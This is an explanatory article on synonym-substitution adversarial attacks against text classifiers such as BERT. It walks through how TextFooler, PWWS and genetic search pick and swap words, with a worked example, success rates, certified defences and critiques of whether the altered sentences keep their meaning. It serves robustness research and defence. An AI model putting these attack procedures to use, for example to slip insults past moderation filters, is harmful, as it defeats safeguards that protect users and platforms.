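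Many words also belong to fixed combinations, or collocations. In examples from Yang and colleagues, replacing one word at a time turns "high school" into "tall school" and "New York" into "Fresh York". Their program therefore looks for synonyms of each two-word phrase first, and finds "secondary school" for "high school". This is an improvement, but their other examples show that phrases have the same problems as words. "Machine learning" becomes "data mining", a different field, and "New York" in the dateline of a news story becomes "Empire State", a nickname for the state, not the city.

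Grammar also limits which synonyms can be substituted. In the same film review, Alzantot and colleagues' program changed "the one part I considered slightly funny" to "the one part I regarded slightly funny". The verbs mean much the same, but "regard" needs "as". Even a filter that checks parts of speech would miss this error, because both words are verbs in the same form.

Near-synonyms also apply to different things. A usage note in Merriam-Webster's entry for *empty* distinguishes "empty", "vacant", "blank", "void" and "vacuous". A flat can be vacant and a page can be blank, but an empty glass is neither. The verb "empty" can replace "clear" when the object is a register or a building, but not when it is a debt or a suspect.

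Technical fields narrow the choice of synonyms most, because they give ordinary words exact meanings. In everyday British English, "shift the snow" and "clear the snow" can be the same request, but in assembly language, whose instructions correspond closely to a processor's operations, "shift" and "clear" are different commands.

A substitution can still preserve the label. For example, a negative film review stays negative when "youngsters" is swapped in. But translating between languages, or from a description into code, leaves much less room for error.

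### Synonyms and missing words in code descriptions

Liguori and colleagues tested such a task with a neural network that translates English descriptions into assembly code. The data consisted of 3,715 pairs of descriptions and code, of which they used 3,105 for training and 305 for the test. They altered every test description in three ways:

1. They replaced at least one word with a neighbour from counter-fitted embeddings. Both words had to be the same part of speech and have a BERTScore above 0.85.
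2. They removed the verbs, such as "store" or "add".
3. They removed words for elements of the programming language, such as "register" or "label".

The researchers then judged by hand whether each output was valid assembly code and whether it did what the original description specified. The last column gives their percentages as numbers of descriptions.

| Test descriptions | Valid code | Correct operation | Correct out of 305 |
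|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.52% | 22.95% | 70 |
| Synonyms | 87.87% | 18.36% | 56 |
| Verbs removed | 89.51% | 14.75% | 45 |
| Language words removed | 88.20% | 20.98% | 64 |

Liguori and colleagues conclude that the model can deal with synonyms. Their figures make this doubtful, because the number of correct outputs fell by a statistically significant fifth. The conclusion fits their automatic comparison better, because the share of outputs identical to the reference code fell only from 19.67% to 18.11%.

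Some of the loss may come from substitutions that changed the meaning, rather than from the model. The researchers judged each output against the original description, so if a "synonym" turned "clear" into "shift", a correct translation of the new description would count as an error. They propose a second measure that compares the output with the altered description, but they report no results for it and don't say how many substitutions kept the meaning. The model also got fewer than a quarter of the original descriptions right, so its results are a poor guide to how current models would do.

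The effect of removing words is easier to interpret. "Store the shellcode pointer in the ESI register" means the same without the word "register", because ESI is the name of a register. Removing language words like this one caused only a small loss, which was not statistically significant. Verbs are often harder to recover. A reader might guess "store" in this example, but "clear the contents of the register" specifies no operation without "clear". The model produced slightly more valid code when verbs were removed, but the increase was not statistically significant. Liguori and colleagues found that the model had produced shorter and simpler code, which was more likely to be valid but often did the wrong thing.

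## How a synonym substitution attack works

Once every word has a candidate set, an attacker has to choose which words to change, which candidate to use for each, and when to stop. Most synonym attacks make these choices by running the target model on altered versions of the text and comparing the scores. These attacks work in what researchers call the black-box setting, where the attacker can see the model's answers and its confidence in them but not its gradient.

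A widely used attack of this kind is TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, describe as a simple but strong baseline. It works as follows:

1. Delete each word in turn and measure how far the model's confidence in its answer falls. Rank the words by this drop and remove the stop words from the ranking.
2. Take the top word and collect its candidate set, which is up to 50 of its nearest neighbours in counter-fitted embeddings with a cosine similarity above 0.7.
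3. Discard candidates that are a different part of speech. Put each remaining candidate into the sentence, and discard it if the sentence embedding moves too far.
4. Run the model on the sentences that are left. If any of them changes the answer, keep the one most similar to the original and stop. Otherwise keep the swap that lowers the confidence most, provided that one does, and go on to the next word.
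5. If the words run out before the answer changes, the attack has failed.

### The importance formula

If the model still gives its original answer y without the word wᵢ, TextFooler measures the word's importance as input reduction does, by the drop in confidence:

I(wᵢ) = p(y | x) − p(y | x without wᵢ).

If deleting the word changes the answer from y to z, TextFooler adds the rise in confidence for the new answer:

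I(wᵢ) = [p(y | x) − p(y | x without wᵢ)] + [p(z | x without wᵢ) − p(z | x)].

When there are only two possible answers, the two brackets are equal, because any decrease in the probability of y increases the probability of z by the same amount. The second formula therefore doubles the score of any word whose deletion flips the answer, which moves that word up the ranking.

Jin and colleagues don't replace stop words such as "the", "when" and "none", because doing so would damage the grammar. Leaving stop words unchanged also protects some of the meaning when the stop word list includes "not", which is often the word whose deletion affects a sentiment classifier most.

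### A worked example

The scores in this example are invented. A classifier labels "The plot is dull and the jokes are not funny" as negative with a confidence of 0.94. The table shows what happens when the program deletes one word. The words left out are all stop words with an importance near zero.

| Deleted word | Confidence in "negative" | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| not | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| dull | 0.71 | 0.23 |
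| plot | 0.88 | 0.06 |
| jokes | 0.91 | 0.03 |
| funny | 0.96 | −0.02 |

Deleting "not" flips the answer, so its importance is (0.94 − 0.44) + (0.56 − 0.06) = 1.00. But "not" is a stop word, so the program skips it and starts with "dull". Suppose the program requires a sentence similarity of at least 0.80.

| Candidate for "dull" | Word similarity | Same part of speech | Sentence similarity | Confidence in "negative" |
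|---|---|---|---|---|
| boring | 0.85 | yes | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| bland | 0.78 | yes | 0.94 | 0.69 |
| blunt | 0.74 | yes | 0.76 (rejected) | |
| boredom | 0.72 | no (rejected) | | |
| lively | 0.35 (rejected) | | | |

"Boring" is the best synonym, but it makes the model slightly more confident in the negative label, so the program keeps "bland". Replacing "plot" with "story" lowers that confidence to 0.58. For "jokes", both "pranks" and "gags" flip the answer, lowering the confidence to 0.35 and 0.38 respectively. The program chooses "gags" because it chooses by similarity once the answer has changed. The model labels the resulting sentence, "The story is bland and the gags are not funny", positive with a confidence of 0.62, although any reader would still call it negative.

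Jin and colleagues write that the filter in the third step compares each altered sentence with the original, but in their pseudocode it compares the sentence with the version before the latest swap. If the filter follows the pseudocode, several small changes could each pass and add up to a large one.

### Why no attack tries everything

If each word in a 20-word sentence has five substitutes, there are six options at each position, counting the original word. That makes

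6²⁰ ≈ 3.7 × 10¹⁵ sentences.

For a 20-word sentence with five possible synonyms per word, a computer testing a thousand versions per second would need about 116,000 years to try every combination. The step-by-step procedure needs at most 121 runs of the model: one for the original sentence, 20 to test deleting each word, and 100 to test the synonyms. On film reviews averaging 215 words, TextFooler ran BERT 1,134 times per review.

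Because the program doesn't try every combination of swaps, it may miss some that would have worked. Yang and colleagues object in particular to ranking the words once and then following that order, since changing the first- and third-ranked words may fool a model when changing the first and second does not. In the example, suppose that "The plot is bland and the gags are not funny" has a score of 0.49. Those two swaps would have been enough, but TextFooler never tries that sentence because it changes "plot" before "jokes".

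A failed attack is therefore weak evidence that a model is robust. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, measured how much an attack can miss. They allowed at most three synonym swaps from PPDB per sentence, which left no more than 5,136 versions of any sentence in their film-review data, few enough to test them all. An ordinary classifier was right on 71.3% of the sentences when *HotFlip* chose the swaps, and on 69.8% when it had to be right on every version. Only the full search found the error caused by replacing "provides" with "gives" in a remark about what Hollywood "too rarely provides".

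The gap was far larger for typing errors, where three changes can produce up to 1.4 million versions of a sentence. A model that Huang and colleagues trained on *HotFlip*'s examples scored 74.9% against *HotFlip* but only 25.8% against the full search.

### Genetic search

Alzantot and colleagues avoid a fixed order by using a genetic algorithm that keeps many altered versions of the text at once. It starts with 60 copies and makes one swap in each. It picks the word at random, favouring words with many close neighbours and excluding common articles and prepositions. It replaces that word with the candidate that most raises the model's confidence in the wrong answer.

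If none of the 60 versions changes the answer, the program creates a new generation. It keeps the best version and randomly draws pairs of "parents" from all 60, including the best, favoring those that raise the wrong answer's score more. At each position, the child takes either parent's word with equal probability. For example, a child of "The plot is bland and the jokes are not funny" and "The plot is dull and the gags are not funny" can inherit both swaps. The program then makes one more swap in each child and repeats the process for up to 20 generations.

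This search chooses positions at random, so it can combine "bland" and "gags" without touching "plot". It also needs more computation. With four candidates for each swap, a full search runs the model roughly 5,000 times. To check that using a population justified the extra computation, Alzantot and colleagues also applied the same kind of swap repeatedly to a single copy. On film reviews, the single-copy method succeeded in 52% of cases, compared with 97% for the genetic search, and it changed more words.

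The search can also replace the same word several times. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) point out in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* that this can make the meaning drift, because a close neighbour of a close neighbour may be quite far from the original word.

### Weighting by saliency

*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2019) introduces PWWS, an attack that also replaces words in a fixed order but chooses that order differently. Deleting a word shows how much the model relies on it, but the word may have no substitute that lowers the score. PWWS therefore considers both how much the model relies on a word and how much a substitute would lower the score.

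For each word, PWWS first tries all the candidates, mainly synonyms from WordNet, and records the largest drop in confidence that any of them causes, ΔPᵢ. It also measures the word's saliency Sᵢ, the drop when an "unknown word" marker takes its place. The priority of the word is

Hᵢ = ΔPᵢ × exp(Sᵢ) / [exp(S₁) + … + exp(Sₙ)].

If replacing "dull" with "bland" lowers the score by 0.25 on its own, "jokes" with "gags" by 0.20, and "plot" with "story" by 0.11, then the saliencies from the deletion table give priorities of about 0.31, 0.21 and 0.12. These figures leave out the denominator, which is the same for every word. PWWS would replace "dull" first and "jokes" second, and succeed with two swaps. Saliency contributes little here, since the largest ratio between two words' weights is 1.22. Because saliency always lies between −1 and 1, that ratio can be at most e², or about 7.4.

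Ren and colleagues tested the combined order by comparing PWWS with a version that ordered words by saliency alone. Both attacked a convolutional network (CNN), which scans short runs of words. PWWS reduced the network's accuracy on film reviews to 5.50% by replacing 3.81% of the words, while the saliency-only version reduced it to 9.64% by replacing 14.38%.

PWWS has no filter for sentence similarity, and some of its candidates are not synonyms. It can replace a named entity, such as a person or place, with the entity of the same type that is most frequent in texts with other labels. In one published example, a reviewer's rating of a film changes from "1/10" to "7", probably through such a swap, although the review is still negative and urges people not to watch the film. TextAttack, a software library that reimplements published attacks, leaves entity swaps out of its version of PWWS because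 they require the whole dataset and its labels. Its results may therefore differ from those of the original attack.

### Success rates from 2018 to 2020

The table shows the share of correct answers that each attack made incorrect and the average share of words it changed. The success rates for PWWS and TextFooler are calculated from the accuracies before and after the attack. An LSTM is an older kind of network that reads a text word by word. "Inference" is the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

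| Attack | Model attacked | Texts | Success | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic search | LSTM | Film reviews | 97% | 14.7% |
| Genetic search | Network that adds up word embeddings | Inference | 70% | 23% |
| PWWS | Two-directional LSTM | Film reviews | 98% | 3.4% |
| PWWS | CNN | News topics | 37% | 16.8% |
| PWWS | LSTM | Question topics | 42% | 35.1% |
| TextFooler | Two-directional LSTM | Film reviews | 99.7% | 5.1% |
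| TextFooler | BERT | Film reviews | 85% | 6.1% |
| TextFooler | BERT | News topics | 87% | 22.0% |
| TextFooler | BERT | Inference | 96% | 18.5% |

These rates are not a fair ranking of the search methods. Alzantot and colleagues counted an attack as a failure if it changed more than 20% of a review, whereas the other two had no such limit. The candidates and filters also differed. *Searching for a Search Method* (2020) notes that papers tend to present their search algorithm as the main contribution, and compares such algorithms while holding the candidates or the number of model runs equal.

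Jin and colleagues tested two parts of the procedure separately. When their program changed the same share of words in short film reviews but picked them at random, BERT's accuracy was 68.3% instead of 11.5%, so most of the drop in accuracy depends on the ranking. Removing the sentence-similarity filter lowered accuracy from 11.5% to 6.2%, but the substitutes got worse. Animated faces described as "very expressive" became "very diction", which the part-of-speech filter should also have stopped. With the similarity filter they became "very affective", which is grammatical but still wrong.

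All the models in the table are small by current standards. The largest is a version of BERT with 110 million parameters, so the rates are mainly of historical interest.

### The attackers' own human checks

The success rates do not show whether the correct answers stayed the same, so each team also asked people.

Alzantot and colleagues showed 100 altered film reviews to 20 volunteers, and 92.3% of the responses matched the original label. The volunteers also rated the difference between the altered and original reviews from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different), and the average was 2.23. The researchers call this difference small, although it is close to the middle of the scale.

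Ren and colleagues had six crowd workers label a mix of original and altered texts, using the originals to measure how often people err without an attack. The workers' accuracy fell from 98% on the originals to 93% on the altered texts for film reviews altered to fool the CNN, from 93% to 88% for those altered to fool the LSTM, and from 63.9% to 58.0% for news. The workers also rated how likely it was that a machine had modified each text, but they did not judge whether the meaning had stayed the same. In all three sets, the altered texts were rated more likely to be machine-modified than the originals.

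Jin and colleagues had two native speakers score how close each altered text was in meaning to its original, with 1 for similar, 0.5 for ambiguous and 0 for dissimilar. The scores averaged 0.91 for film reviews and 0.86 for inference. People gave the original and altered texts the same label in 92% of cases for film reviews and 85% for inference. Some of the disagreement is ordinary inconsistency in labeling, but in other cases the model may have been right to change its answer. Independent reviewers later judged such substitutions more harshly.

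### Bounds over every combination

Training a model on altered texts did little to defend it against new ones in two studies. Alzantot and colleagues added 1,000 altered texts to the training data, and the model learned to classify those almost perfectly but was no more robust to new ones. When Jin and colleagues trained BERT on altered texts, its accuracy under attack on film reviews rose only from 11.5% to 18.7%. With the synonym lists that Jia and colleagues used, the median film review has 10³¹ possible versions, too many for any training set to cover.

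Jia and colleagues therefore calculate limits that hold for all versions at once. For each word, the program compares the embeddings of the word and its listed substitutes, and records the lowest and highest value at each position. These limits form a box that contains all of those embeddings. The program then calculates the lowest and highest score that any point in the box could produce. If the score is a weighted sum of inputs, the program finds the lowest score by using the lower limit of each input whose weight is positive and the upper limit of each input whose weight is negative.

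The invented embeddings used earlier can serve as an example. "Expensive" was (4, 3), "pricey" (4.4, 3.6) and "costly" (3, 4), so the first number lies between 3 and 4.4 and the second between 3 and 4. Suppose that a model labels a hotel review a complaint about the price if

score = −x₁ + 2x₂ − 1

is above 0, where x₁ and x₂ are the two numbers in the embedding. The limits are

- lowest: −4.4 + 2 × 3 − 1 = 0.6
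- highest: −3 + 2 × 4 − 1 = 4.

Even the lowest is above 0, so none of the three words can change the answer. The program has certified this without running the model on each word. This saves no work with three words, but for a 20-word sentence with five substitutes per word, the program looks up only 120 embeddings to cover 3.7 × 10¹⁵ sentences. In a network with several layers, the limits on one layer's output become the limits on the next layer's input. Huang and colleagues developed a similar method at the same time. It needs only two passes through the network, one for the lower limits and one for the upper.

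The limits are wider than the range of true scores. The three words score 1, 1.8 and 4, but the lower limit is 0.6 because it comes from the point (4.4, 3), which doesn't correspond to any word. If the formula subtracted 1.8 instead of 1, all three words would still score above 0, but the lower limit would be −0.2 and the program could not certify the answer. An answer that the program can't certify may therefore still be safe. In deeper networks, the gap between the limits and the true scores accumulates from layer to layer.

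To keep the limits tight, Jia and colleagues train the model to reduce a weighted average of its ordinary error and the highest error the limits allow. The table shows percentage accuracy for a CNN on 1,000 film reviews. "Certified" means the limits guarantee the right answer for every listed combination.

| Training | Under genetic attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9 | 0.1 |
| With random substitutions added | 35.2 | 0.3 |
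| With interval bounds | 75.0 | 74.2 |

The attack may miss some failures, and the limits may count some that don't exist, so the true accuracy over all combinations lies between the two columns. For the model in the last row, that accuracy is known to within a percentage point. Certifying the 1,000 reviews took five seconds, while the attack took over three hours. But accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 89% to 81%.

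Neither team certified a model as deep as BERT. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that the limits become too loose to use with BERT. It proposes another method, which certifies 76.45% of film reviews.

### Giving synonyms one code

*Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2019) maps synonyms to a single word before the text reaches the model. If "film", "movie" and "flick" all become "movie", replacing one with another does not change the model's input.

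The program goes through the vocabulary from the most frequent word to the rarest. For each word without a code, it looks at up to ten neighbours within a distance of 0.5 in counter-fitted embeddings. If any of them have codes, the program gives the word the code of the closest one. Otherwise the word becomes its own code. In either case, the program then gives the same code to any neighbours without one. The model is trained as usual on the encoded text, so the method works with any network.

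On film reviews, encoding raised an LSTM's accuracy under the PWWS attack from 2.2% to 77.3%, and BERT's from 40.7% to 89.3%. Accuracy on unaltered reviews fell by only 0.5 points for the LSTM and 2.8 for BERT. With interval bounds, the LSTM scored 70.0% under the same attack and 79.5% on unaltered reviews. The accuracies under attack come from samples of 200 texts that the models had classified correctly. Unlike interval bounds, encoding gives no guarantee, because two neighbours can end up with different codes, and swapping them still changes the input.

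### Why the synonym list matters

Both defences assume that the listed words are interchangeable. If the list for "expensive" also includes "cheaper", at (4, 2), then "cheaper" scores −4 + 4 − 1 = −1 in the hotel example, and the model no longer labels the text a complaint. That is the right answer for a cheaper hotel, but the program counts it as a failure. Training the model until it passes would teach it to treat "cheaper" as "expensive". Tramèr and colleagues found the same fault in the image model that was certified to keep its answer even when the picture was changed to show a different digit.

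A synonym list can also be too short. A certificate that covers "pricey" and "costly" does not cover "overpriced", inserted words or rephrased sentences. Jia and colleagues say their guarantee covers only substitutions from the list.

As evidence that substituting the listed words preserves the label, they rely on the human study by Alzantot and colleagues, whose lists they adapted. They also made two changes to limit drift, setting each word's substitutes based on the original sentence and allowing only one replacement per word. But the study covered 100 altered reviews, while the certificate for a single typical review covers 10³¹ versions, including many in which nearly every word has changed.

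Merging words makes errors in the list worse. Jia and colleagues considered giving one embedding to all words connected by a chain of neighbours, but this would have put 19,122 of 50,000 words in the same group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". Wang and colleagues keep their groups smaller by limiting distance and the number of neighbours, and accuracy under attack fell when they allowed distances much above 0.5. To see whether lost distinctions matter, they replaced 10% of the words in news texts with arbitrary words. A CNN's accuracy dropped by only 2.4%, which shows that the topic of a news story depends little on any one word. But a translation system would lose information it needs, because it has to render "youngsters" and "kids" differently.

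## Whether the changed sentences keep their meaning

Attackers count a success whenever the model's answer changes, and certified defences cover only the words on their lists. Both rely on the substitutes being synonyms. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, tested this by examining the words that well-known attacks put into sentences. Most were not synonyms of the original word in that context, and the usual filters did not reliably remove those that weren't.

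### Synonyms of the wrong sense

Chiang and Lee began with PWWS, which looks up substitutes in WordNet. In a film review with the sentence "I highly recommend it", "recommend" means to express a good opinion, and WordNet lists only one synonym for that sense, "commend". For another sense, to push for something, it lists "urge" and "advocate". PWWS pools the synonyms of all senses, so it may change the sentence to "I highly urge it".

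To see how often this happens, they used a published collection of PWWS attacks on a BERT model trained on AG News, a set of short news texts in four categories: world, sports, business, and science and technology. The attack had succeeded in 57.25% of cases, producing 4,140 altered texts with 26,600 swapped words. For each swap, a program determined which sense the original word had in its sentence and checked whether the replacement was a synonym in that sense. Only 20.2% of the replacements were, while 75.4% were synonyms of some other sense. For example, "blood" became "lineage" in a text about a scientist who had analysed a poisoned politician's blood. About 3.8% of the replacements were different forms of the original word, such as a noun in place of a verb.

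Pooling the senses makes this outcome likely, because many senses, such as the computing sense of "clear", have no synonyms of their own. Chiang and Lee recommend using only synonyms of the sense the word has in the sentence, but this would leave the attack with far fewer words to try.

The percentages are approximate. WordNet divides senses so finely that a synonym from a neighbouring sense may be harmless, and the program that chose the senses must have made some mistakes. Some of the 75.4% are therefore probably acceptable. But a synonym in the right sense can still be a bad substitute, as when "considered slightly funny" becomes "regarded slightly funny".

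### What the candidate sets contain

Chiang and Lee then examined three other sources of substitutes. They took the words that TextFooler had replaced in AG News and collected 30 candidates for each from counter-fitted embeddings, from BERT with the word hidden, and from BERT with the word left visible. The table shows the average number of each kind among the 30.

| Source | Synonyms in the right sense | Synonyms in another sense | Opposites | Other forms of the word | Everything else |
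|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-fitted embeddings | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0 | 1.55 | 27.22 |
| BERT, word hidden | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 28.93 |
| BERT, word visible | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 1.19 | 27.99 |

The sets from counter-fitted embeddings contained an average of 0.22 synonyms in the right sense, so at least 78% of the sets contained none. For BERT with the word hidden, at least 92% of the sets contained none.

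These results count a word as a synonym only if WordNet lists it as one, so even an ideal set of 30 candidates would often score low. In the register example, "empty" is an acceptable replacement for "clear", but the method would put it under "everything else". This contradicts Chiang and Lee's view that a valid replacement must at least be a WordNet synonym. They acknowledge that nobody rated the words in the last column, so the share of usable candidates is unknown.

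Judging by the altered texts, the share of changed sentences that keep their meaning is probably not high. In a report about a private space flight, TextFooler changed "Second Private Team" to "Second Privy Remit" and "manned rocket" to "desolate bomb". In another text, it changed the location of arthritis patients from Singapore to Malaysia.

### How well the filters work

A poor set of candidate words would do little harm if the filters removed the unsuitable ones. The most common filter, a minimum cosine similarity between word embeddings, works only if valid swaps have higher similarities than invalid ones.

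Chiang and Lee measured this with the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of accepted swaps that are valid, and recall is the share of valid swaps that the filter accepts. Suppose four swaps have similarities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and only those at 0.9 and 0.7 are valid. A threshold of 0.85 accepts one valid swap and no others, so precision is 1 and recall is 0.5. A threshold of 0.65 accepts three swaps, two of them valid, so precision falls to 0.67 and recall rises to 1. The area averages precision over the levels of recall, which gives about 0.83 here. A perfect filter scores 1, and Chiang and Lee put a random filter's score at 0.5.

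They treated synonyms in the right sense as valid and compared them with one kind of invalid swap at a time.

| Invalid swaps | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
| Opposites | 0.980 |
| Random rare words | 0.919 |
| Random common words | 0.900 |
| Synonyms in another sense | 0.627 |
| Other forms of the same word | 0.433 |

The filter rejects opposites very well, as counter-fitting was designed to do, but it barely separates the senses of a word. It gives higher scores to other forms of a word than to true synonyms, so a higher threshold would keep "recommends" and discard "commend".

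Many attacks also require a minimum similarity between the sentence embeddings of the original and changed text. Chiang and Lee tested the Universal Sentence Encoder, which TextFooler uses, by replacing one to ten words per text with words of a single kind. Opposites lowered the similarity about as much as synonyms did, and it made no difference whether the synonyms matched the word's sense in the text. With random common words, the similarity stayed above roughly 0.80. Since attacks often set the threshold at around 0.85 or lower, even random words come close to passing. In an example from Herel and colleagues, the encoder gives "This movie is so good" a similarity of 0.90 to "This movie is so bad" and 0.89 to "This movie is so tasty".

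Morris (2020), in *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples*, judged the Universal Sentence Encoder more favourably, as an effective filter, but considered BERTScore nearly useless. The disagreement may be partly because Morris replaced words with opposites anywhere in the sentence, whereas Chiang and Lee replaced only words that TextFooler had changed.

The third filter was LanguageTool, a free grammar checker. Chiang and Lee took 1,039 news texts in which it found no errors and changed an average of 4.37 verbs per text to a wrong form. LanguageTool then reported 0.97 errors per text, so it missed more than three quarters of them. This matters most for TFAdjusted, a stricter version of TextFooler that combines LanguageTool with a word-similarity threshold of 0.90. Chiang and Lee found that TFAdjusted's swaps were often ungrammatical because the high threshold favours other forms of the same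 word and LanguageTool misses many of the resulting errors.

### How people rated the changes

Jin and colleagues presented TextFooler as an attack that preserves meaning, grammar and the labels people give. Morris and colleagues suspected that earlier surveys had obtained good ratings because they asked whether the texts were "similar". People may well say yes when only a few words differ in a long text, even if those words change the meaning. Morris and colleagues therefore asked whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average was 3.28 for TextFooler and 2.70 for the genetic attack, both below the minimum of 4 ("agree") that the researchers had set. LanguageTool, a grammar checker, also detected new grammatical errors in 38% of the altered texts, and the true share is probably higher because the tool misses many errors.

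Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, had crowd workers rate individual word swaps made by four attacks. These were TextFooler, PWWS, BERT-Attack and BAE, the last two of which take candidate words from BERT. For each attack, workers saw 100 swaps with a few words of context and rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that the swap preserved the fragment's meaning, where 5 means "somewhat agree".

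| Attack | Average rating | Swaps rated above 5 | Estimated share of valid attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.47 | 24% | about 4% |
| PWWS | 2.70 | 13% | slightly under 4% |
| BERT-Attack | 2.55 | 7% | under 2% |
| BAE | 1.85 | 3% | about 1% |

When workers rated other pairs of words without context, PWWS did much better, averaging 3.83. This fits what Chiang and Lee found, because "recommend" and "urge" look like synonyms until one reads the sentence.

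The last column is a calculation. An attack usually swaps several words, and Hauser and colleagues call it valid only if every swap is valid. If q is the share of valid swaps and p(i) the share of successful attacks that change i words, then

share of valid attacks ≈ p(1) × q + p(2) × q² + p(3) × q³ + …

TextFooler's q is 0.24, so an attack that changes one word has a 24% chance of being valid. The chance drops to 5.8% with two changed words and 1.4% with three. Hauser and colleagues use this calculation to reach their main claim, that 96% to 99% of successful attacks do not preserve meaning.

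The formula treats the swaps in a text as independent. Hauser and colleagues argue that this makes the estimate of valid attacks too high, because a reader is less likely to accept several changes at once. But assuming independence could also make the estimate too low. Suppose all the swaps are good in 24% of the texts and bad in the others. The share of good swaps is still 24%, but 24% of the attacks are valid, however many words they change. Good swaps probably cluster to some extent, because some texts contain more words with close synonyms.

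Ratings of whole texts avoid this problem. Herel and colleagues had five people with native or near-native English compare up to 100 altered texts per dataset with the originals. They counted a text's meaning as preserved if its average score was at least 2.5 on a scale from 1 to 4. The target models were versions of RoBERTa. The table gives TextFooler's success rate in percent before and after removing the texts that failed this check.

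| Texts | Success | Success after human check | Share of successes that kept the meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences from film reviews | 96.4 | 41.5 | 43% |
| Tweets, some with hate speech | 69.1 | 27.0 | 39% |
| Tweets, some offensive | 75.4 | 20.4 | 27% |
| Yelp reviews of businesses | 90.5 | 7.2 | 8% |

By this measure, 57% to 92% of the successes were invalid. This range is less extreme than Hauser and colleagues' estimate, but the standard was also more lenient. Annotators had to ignore grammatical flaws and judge whether the two texts had "similar meaning", the kind of wording that Morris and colleagues warn against. Yelp reviews are much longer than the other texts, so an attack has more words to change and more chances to alter the meaning.

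### Success under stricter filters

Better filters lower the success rate, as we would expect if many successes depend on bad substitutes. Morris and colleagues chose TFAdjusted's thresholds so that people would on average agree that the meaning was the same. They set the minimum similarity at 0.90 for words, up from 0.5 in the version of TextFooler they tested, and at 0.98 for sentences. The attack's success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. When Herel and colleagues ran TFAdjusted against RoBERTa, it succeeded on at most 2.6% of the texts in any dataset.

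Even a much looser word-similarity filter has a large effect on attacks that had none. Hauser and colleagues added one with a threshold of 0.5 to three attacks on BERT. The table shows the success rates in percent before and after.

| Attack | AG News | Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| PWWS | 64.95 → 16.38 | 92.23 → 33.26 |
| BERT-Attack | 79.43 → 20.72 | 93.47 → 49.53 |
| BAE | 14.27 → 0.32 | 31.50 → 0.41 |

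Filters also explain some of the differences in success rate between attacks. TextFooler's reported success rate was higher than the genetic attack's, but when Morris and colleagues applied the same filters to both, the genetic attack succeeded more often.

A low success rate under strict filters does not prove that the model is robust, because the filters may have removed good substitutes too. Hauser and colleagues criticize TFAdjusted on this ground and point out that people accepted many swaps below its thresholds. Herel and colleagues' results support this criticism. They used a sentence filter built from classifiers trained on human labels, and TextFooler's success rate after the human check was 61.4% on film-review sentences, 45.9% on hate speech, 36.7% on Yelp and 30.7% on offensive tweets. Even allowing for the lenient standard, these figures are hard to reconcile with the title *BERT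 is Robust!* A large share of the published successes were invalid, but models of that generation also failed on many valid substitutions.

Hauser and colleagues also support their title by showing that a simple defence stops most of the attacks. During training, they add copies of each text with randomly chosen substitutes, including poor ones. At test time, they make eight randomly altered copies of a text and add up the model's scores for them. TextFooler's success rate on AG News fell from 84.99% to 3.93%, while accuracy on unaltered texts fell by less than one point. This shows that the weakness is easy to repair, but also that the model was not robust before the repair. Training on bad substitutes can also make a model less accurate. In Morris and colleagues' experiments, this happened with TextFooler's altered texts but not with TFAdjusted's.

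### Whether preserving the label is enough

A defender of these attacks can reply that edits used to test a classifier need only preserve the correct label. A negative review with "pranks" in place of "jokes" is still negative, and a model that classifies it as positive is wrong. On this view, judging the edits by surveys about meaning is stricter than the test requires.

Some evidence supports this reply. In the attackers' own surveys, people gave the altered film reviews the original label in more than 90% of cases. *Elephant in the Room* (2020) had people rate meaning, fluency and sentiment separately and concluded that TextFooler was generally the best of the attacks it compared.

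Other evidence suggests that the changed sentences do not always keep their meaning. *AdvExpander* (2020) had crowd workers decide whether altered pairs of Quora questions were duplicates. Their accuracy fell to 71.5% on TextFooler's versions, mostly because of poor substitutes such as "mechanised engineer" for "mechanical engineer". Their accuracy on *AdvExpander*'s own altered examples was close to their accuracy on the original questions, which the paper considers acceptable. Small differences in meaning often decide whether two questions are duplicates, so this task leaves less room for error than judging sentiment does.

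Even in sentiment classification, word substitution can change the correct label. Morris and colleagues quote a review containing the phrase "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride", which TextFooler changed to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT's prediction changed from positive to negative, and most readers would probably also judge the new version negative.

Human writers have the same difficulty. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), people rewrote film reviews to fool a model, under strict instructions to keep the edits valid. Independent readers judged that only 58% of the rewrites that fooled the model still had the intended sentiment.

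Selection probably accounts for much of this. An attack keeps only the texts on which the model changes its answer, and a good model changes its answer when the label has changed. Suppose a program makes 1,000 altered reviews and the sentiment has changed in only 50 of them. The model correctly changes its answer on all 50 and wrongly changes it on 50 of the other 950. Half of the attack's 100 successes are then invalid, although 95% of the altered reviews kept their label. The invalid share grows as the model improves. Researchers therefore have to check the successful texts, not just a random sample of all the altered ones.

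The purpose of the attack also matters. Someone who wants to get an insult past a moderation filter needs readers to understand the insult, so a version that has lost its meaning is useless even if it still counts as offensive.

### Synonym swaps on current language models

The attacks above targeted BERT and similar models. Most work on large language models uses no search. Researchers rewrite a benchmark's questions once, without using the target model to choose the words, and compare its scores on the original and rewritten versions. This removes the selection effect, but the rewritten questions must still mean the same as the originals.

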